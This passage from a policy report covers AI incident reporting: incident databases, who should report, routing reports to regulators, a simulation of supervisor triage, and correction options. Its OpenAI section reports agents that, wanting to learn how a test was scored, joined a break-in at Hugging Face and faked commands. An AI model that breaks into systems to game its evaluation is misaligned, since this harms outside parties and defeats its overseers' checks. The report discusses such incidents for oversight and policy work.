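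A non-profit could take a wider range of reports, but Wei and Heim find that existing independent databases lack support from industry and government. They contrast these with an American database of dam failures, which combines records from federal programmes, engineers and private collections. The Future Society, a non-profit, has called for a national AI incident database in the United States that companies could report to. Supporters include the Federation of American Scientists and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

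None of these national bodies could trace a fault abroad on its own. Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) presents another proposal from The Future Society, which judges existing ways of sharing information about such risks between countries inadequate. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* gives xAI's chatbot, which began generating thousands of sexualised images of people without their consent in December 2025, as an example of missing coordination. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD's reporting framework is meant to serve as a global benchmark. It could help countries match their records if its seven compulsory fields included the model, but the OECD still couldn't make companies answer questions.

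A workable division would have sector regulators receive reports about products and an AI regulator pool those reports by base model. The AI regulator would then have evidence from apps and toys without needing expertise in medicine.

### Who should have to report

The argument for putting the duty on downstream firms is that they know what the product is for, who uses it and, often, who complained. They can also change the product's instructions the same day. The EU's rules for high-risk products largely follow this reasoning. The duty could instead fall on model providers, since there are few of them and one repair to a model can reach every product running on it. Gailmard and colleagues would make reporting compulsory for the main developers and voluntary for downstream firms.

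Cases from earlier in the report test both positions.

| Case | Who had the evidence | Who could fix the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A wellness app tells a user to stop a heart medicine (invented) | The app firm, after a complaint | The provider or the app firm, depending on the cause |
| 348 custom GPTs break rules in ways GPT-4 reproduces | Outside testers | OpenAI, for most of them at once |
| The Miko 3 toy mishears a child and talks about a shooting game | The toymaker and outside testers | The toymaker |
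| Composer 2 deletes a customer's files (invented) | Cursor | Cursor; Moonshot only if the fault began in Kimi K2.5 |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI |

If only providers had to report harms, they would depend on the app firm, the toymaker and Cursor to volunteer what they knew. If the duty fell only on downstream firms, nobody would have to report the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no downstream product. The makers of custom GPTs could also file 348 separate reports, and few of them could tell that they had inherited the problem.

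Downstream firms should therefore have to report what happened, and providers should have to investigate and report whether the original model reproduces the failure and which other customers might have it. If both had to file the same report, each might wait for the other. The downstream firm's report could be a single page, so small firms wouldn't have to pay for an investigation, although they would still need to keep a log. For an open-weight model, a company hosting it might be able to do part of the provider's work, but the firm that adapted the model would often have to compare its version with the original itself.

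### From one user to every affected product

Suppose a health app recommends ten times the right dose of a medicine, and the user notices after taking it. A report could reach other firms in five steps:

1. The user presses a button beside the answer, and the app attaches the time, conversation and model version. This fails if the user is too ill to report or never connects the illness with the app.
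2. The app firm removes personal details and sends the record to the provider, along with its own instructions to the model. At the same time, it sends a short notice to the regulator. It may stay silent for fear of losing access to the model, as FoloToy did after the tests of its toy bear.
3. The provider repeats the question on the same version, with and without the app's instructions, and looks for similar answers elsewhere. This fails if it has withdrawn that version or if other customers' contracts prevent it from keeping their data.
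4. The regulator joins the two firms' reports under one number and compares them with reports about other products. This fails if the firms report to different authorities that don't share records.
5. The provider warns every customer using the affected version for medical advice, and the regulator publishes a notice if customers can't be reached privately. This fails if the provider doesn't know which customers run health apps.

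Regulators could receive many more reports if app firms notified them directly as well as through the model provider. If each firm passed on 60% of the reports it should, a chain from app firm to provider to regulator would deliver 36% of them. Adding direct notice would raise this to about 74% if failures on the two routes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since an app firm that hides a complaint from its provider will usually hide it from the regulator too. Users therefore need their own way to report to the regulator.

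Existing European rules support parts of this route. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice encourages providers to cooperate with downstream firms and mentions agreements to share information. It also warns that evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a provider learns of a serious incident. Companies must investigate serious incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement for the maker of an AI system to report the result. A regulator could therefore be notified of an incident but never learn its cause.

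### When reports outnumber the people reading them

A reporting route that works well will bring in more reports than a regulator can investigate. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated a supervisor in this position that receives reports from three sources. Two of the researchers work at the European Commission's research centre, though the paper doesn't represent the Commission's views.

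| Assumption | Ordinary users | Crowdsourced testers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reports per month | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| Average work per report, in arbitrary units | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| Average accessibility, from 0 to 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Scale of potential damage | 100 | 200 | 500 |

"Accessibility" means how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. The averages for work and accessibility come from the probability distributions the researchers chose. Under these assumptions, five expert reports take about as much work as 25 reports from ordinary users.

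Each simulation lasted 15 months. The supervisor spent the first three measuring the workload and then had the capacity to handle half of it. Each report received a priority score:

priority = ln(1 + accessibility × potential damage)

A user's report with accessibility 0.7 and damage 100 would score about 4.3. An expert's report with accessibility 0.3 and damage 1,000 would score about 5.7, so a supervisor following the scores would read the expert's report first. The researchers ran four policies 100 times each.

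| Policy | Average damage score of reports handled |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 |
| Random order | 205 |
| Highest priority first | 559 |
| High priority, balanced across types of risk | 458 |

Putting the highest priorities first tripled the average damage score compared with first come, first served. That is unsurprising, because damage is part of the priority score. The more interesting result came when the researchers let reporters respond to how the supervisor treated them. Each source had an incentive level, which changed every month:

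new incentive = old incentive × [1 + *γ*(share handled − share expected)]

Here *γ* sets how quickly reporters react, and the model keeps the incentive to report between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose *γ* is 0.2 and users expect the supervisor to handle half their reports, but it handles only 30%. Their incentive then falls by 4% a month. If the number of reports fell at the same rate, users would send about 15 a month after a year instead of 25.

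In the researchers' simulation, experts' incentive to report rose, while that of users and crowdsourced testers fell. Security and alignment problems became rarer because the supervisor kept dealing with them, but problems with user experience and content moderation returned. A supervisor who judged the situation by the reports it received could easily conclude that users were satisfied when they had been discouraged from reporting.

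The researchers built this reaction into their model as an assumption, and nobody observed it in real reporters. They also assumed that experts never report privacy, misinformation or bias. When they applied their policies to 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations that software had identified as toxic, high-priority cases again came first. But nobody had filed those conversations as reports, so this check can't show whether people give up when a regulator ignores them.

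The simulation also treats every report as a separate event, which doesn't suit a fault in a base model. Suppose 200 users of different products report the same mild problem, and each report scores 4.3. A single expert report would go ahead of all of them. If the supervisor first grouped the user reports by model and gave the combined case 200 times the damage, the case would score about 9.5 and go to the top. Grouping would also save work, because one investigation could cover all 200 reports. A supervisor could also set aside some staff time for randomly chosen user reports, to check for problems it was missing.

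The AI Office has to make such choices with a small staff. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 people in six teams in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission had proposed 38 more people for the office, subject to the 2027 budget. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 implementing the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

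Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This makes sense for catastrophic risks, but a similar policy drove ordinary users away in the simulation, which is another reason to let sector regulators handle most reports about products.

### What can follow a report

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out ways for a developer to respond when a released model proves dangerous, from limiting particular users or features to shutting the model down completely. Regulators and product makers have further options.

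| Action | Who can take it | Cost to firms that depend on the model | If the model is open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Provider, product maker or regulator | Staff time and perhaps lost customers | Possible, but the maker may not know whom to warn |
| Repairing the model or restoring an earlier version | Provider | Retesting; some products may behave differently | The maker can publish a repair, but each firm must install it |
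| Limiting features, uses or the number of requests | Provider or host | Some products lose functions | A host can limit its own service |
| Suspending a customer | Provider or host | That firm's product stops or changes model | A host can do it, but the firm can move |
| Withdrawing the model | Provider, perhaps on a regulator's order | Every dependent product stops or changes model | The maker can stop distributing it, but existing copies still work |
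| Recalling the product | Product maker, perhaps on a regulator's order | Refunds, repairs and lost sales | Possible whichever model is inside |

Withdrawing a model often hurts firms that did nothing wrong. In the earlier invented example, an update to a model used in 500 products raised serious harms from 100 a month to 300. Restoring the previous version would prevent about 200 of them and keep every product running. Withdrawing the model would prevent all 300 but could leave 500 firms without a working product. If some of those products helped doctors or people in crisis, the withdrawal could itself cause harm.

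A narrower measure is therefore usually the better first step when the provider knows where the fault is. Until it knows, a temporary suspension may be justified if people are dying or an agent is attacking other computers. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, prepare teams for such decisions and agree in advance with downstream users that corrections may happen. A contract with a hospital, for instance, could name an earlier version of the model as a fallback and give the hospital a telephone number. Firms are also more likely to report a fault if they expect a repair than if they expect to be cut off.

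Once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses control of them. It can publish a corrected version, but existing fine-tuned copies, and any copies made from those, will not include the correction. The most dependable remedies are then for hosting sites to remove or label the faulty file and for regulators to act against products that still use it, although neither can stop a hobbyist from running the model at home.

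### What outside investigators could examine at OpenAI

Choosing the right correction requires knowing what caused the failure. In August 2026, two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, with unusually close access for outsiders. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

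OpenAI agreed to let the investigators examine which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they collaborated and whether the test itself contributed. The investigators read a message board on which about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and interviewed nine researchers in some depth.

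From this evidence they could reconstruct motives that a log of the break-in alone would not have shown. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they got them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

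The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's response. The investigators did not examine whether the episode was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, because the agreement excluded those questions too. They could request data but not search the company's systems. OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident, so they couldn't test whether it would behave differently under different instructions.

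OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They said this concern had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

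Some limits came from the incident itself. At least 7% of the records contained faked commands, all apparently small experiments by the agents. Wijk and colleagues had far too much text for three people to analyse, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and the team could not rule out that the model had misled them.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and gave the investigators about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out what was missing, it invited them back twice and provided a much fuller set, which led them to revise and expand the report. A company under less public scrutiny might have stopped after the first visit, so an investigation board would need the legal right to ask for missing records.

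To investigate a downstream product, it would need that right over several companies, whereas the METR team found nearly everything at one company, OpenAI.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

A few weeks later, GovAI published a brief by Zaheed Kara on making such investigations less dependent on goodwill. It recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends wider reporting of near misses and internal incidents, rules on preserving data, a trial of legal protection, and more reliable ways to identify the agent involved. Developers would have to plan repairs, governments would check that developers made them, and the whole industry would learn the lessons.

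Reporting and investigating near misses could become very expensive if the term covered every strange action a monitor stopped. The METR team alone used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to study one incident. A narrower rule could cover cases in which an agent got past a control and only chance or outside intervention prevented harm. Investigators could then examine the most serious cases and a few others that seemed likely to happen again elsewhere. Including internal tests would add work, but it would cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in.

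Preserving data is easier than reconstructing it, and keeping records of a company's own tests raises fewer privacy problems than keeping customers' conversations. A rule that made providers keep all conversations would end the confidentiality that some hospitals and law firms depend on. The rule could instead require firms to save the relevant conversation, the model version and the instructions as soon as somebody reports harm, but that would work only if the firm still had them.

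Reports can contain trade secrets, and a detailed report could teach criminals how to repeat an attack. Stein and colleagues share the second concern but warn that complete confidentiality can let commercial interests conflict with public safety. A regulator could receive the full evidence, other developers a description of the failed safeguard, and the public a summary once a repair was available. Users still at risk should be warned before the repair is ready. For example, a warning could name a health app that is giving dangerous doses without revealing any secret worth protecting.

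Identifying agents better carries little risk to secrecy, but the identifiers would need the same protection from tampering as an agent's logs. Criminals using open-weight models could leave the identifiers out.

**Liability.** IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes legal protection for companies that take part in reporting, and suggests that they pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they cooperate in good faith. A law could limit the protection to the regulator's penalties so that victims could still sue. A company that left out a central fact, as Cruise did about its robotaxi, should lose the protection.

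That narrower protection might not persuade companies whose main fear is private lawsuits. GovAI's choice of a pilot is sensible, because nobody yet knows how much such protection would change what AI companies report. A pilot could compare how promptly and completely companies reported before and after they received the protection.

Sharing lessons across the industry would help downstream firms most if those firms were included. A provider that fixed a fault would then have to explain what had gone wrong to the makers of health apps and toys as well as to its competitors. Those firms could check their own records for people who had already received bad advice because of the fault.
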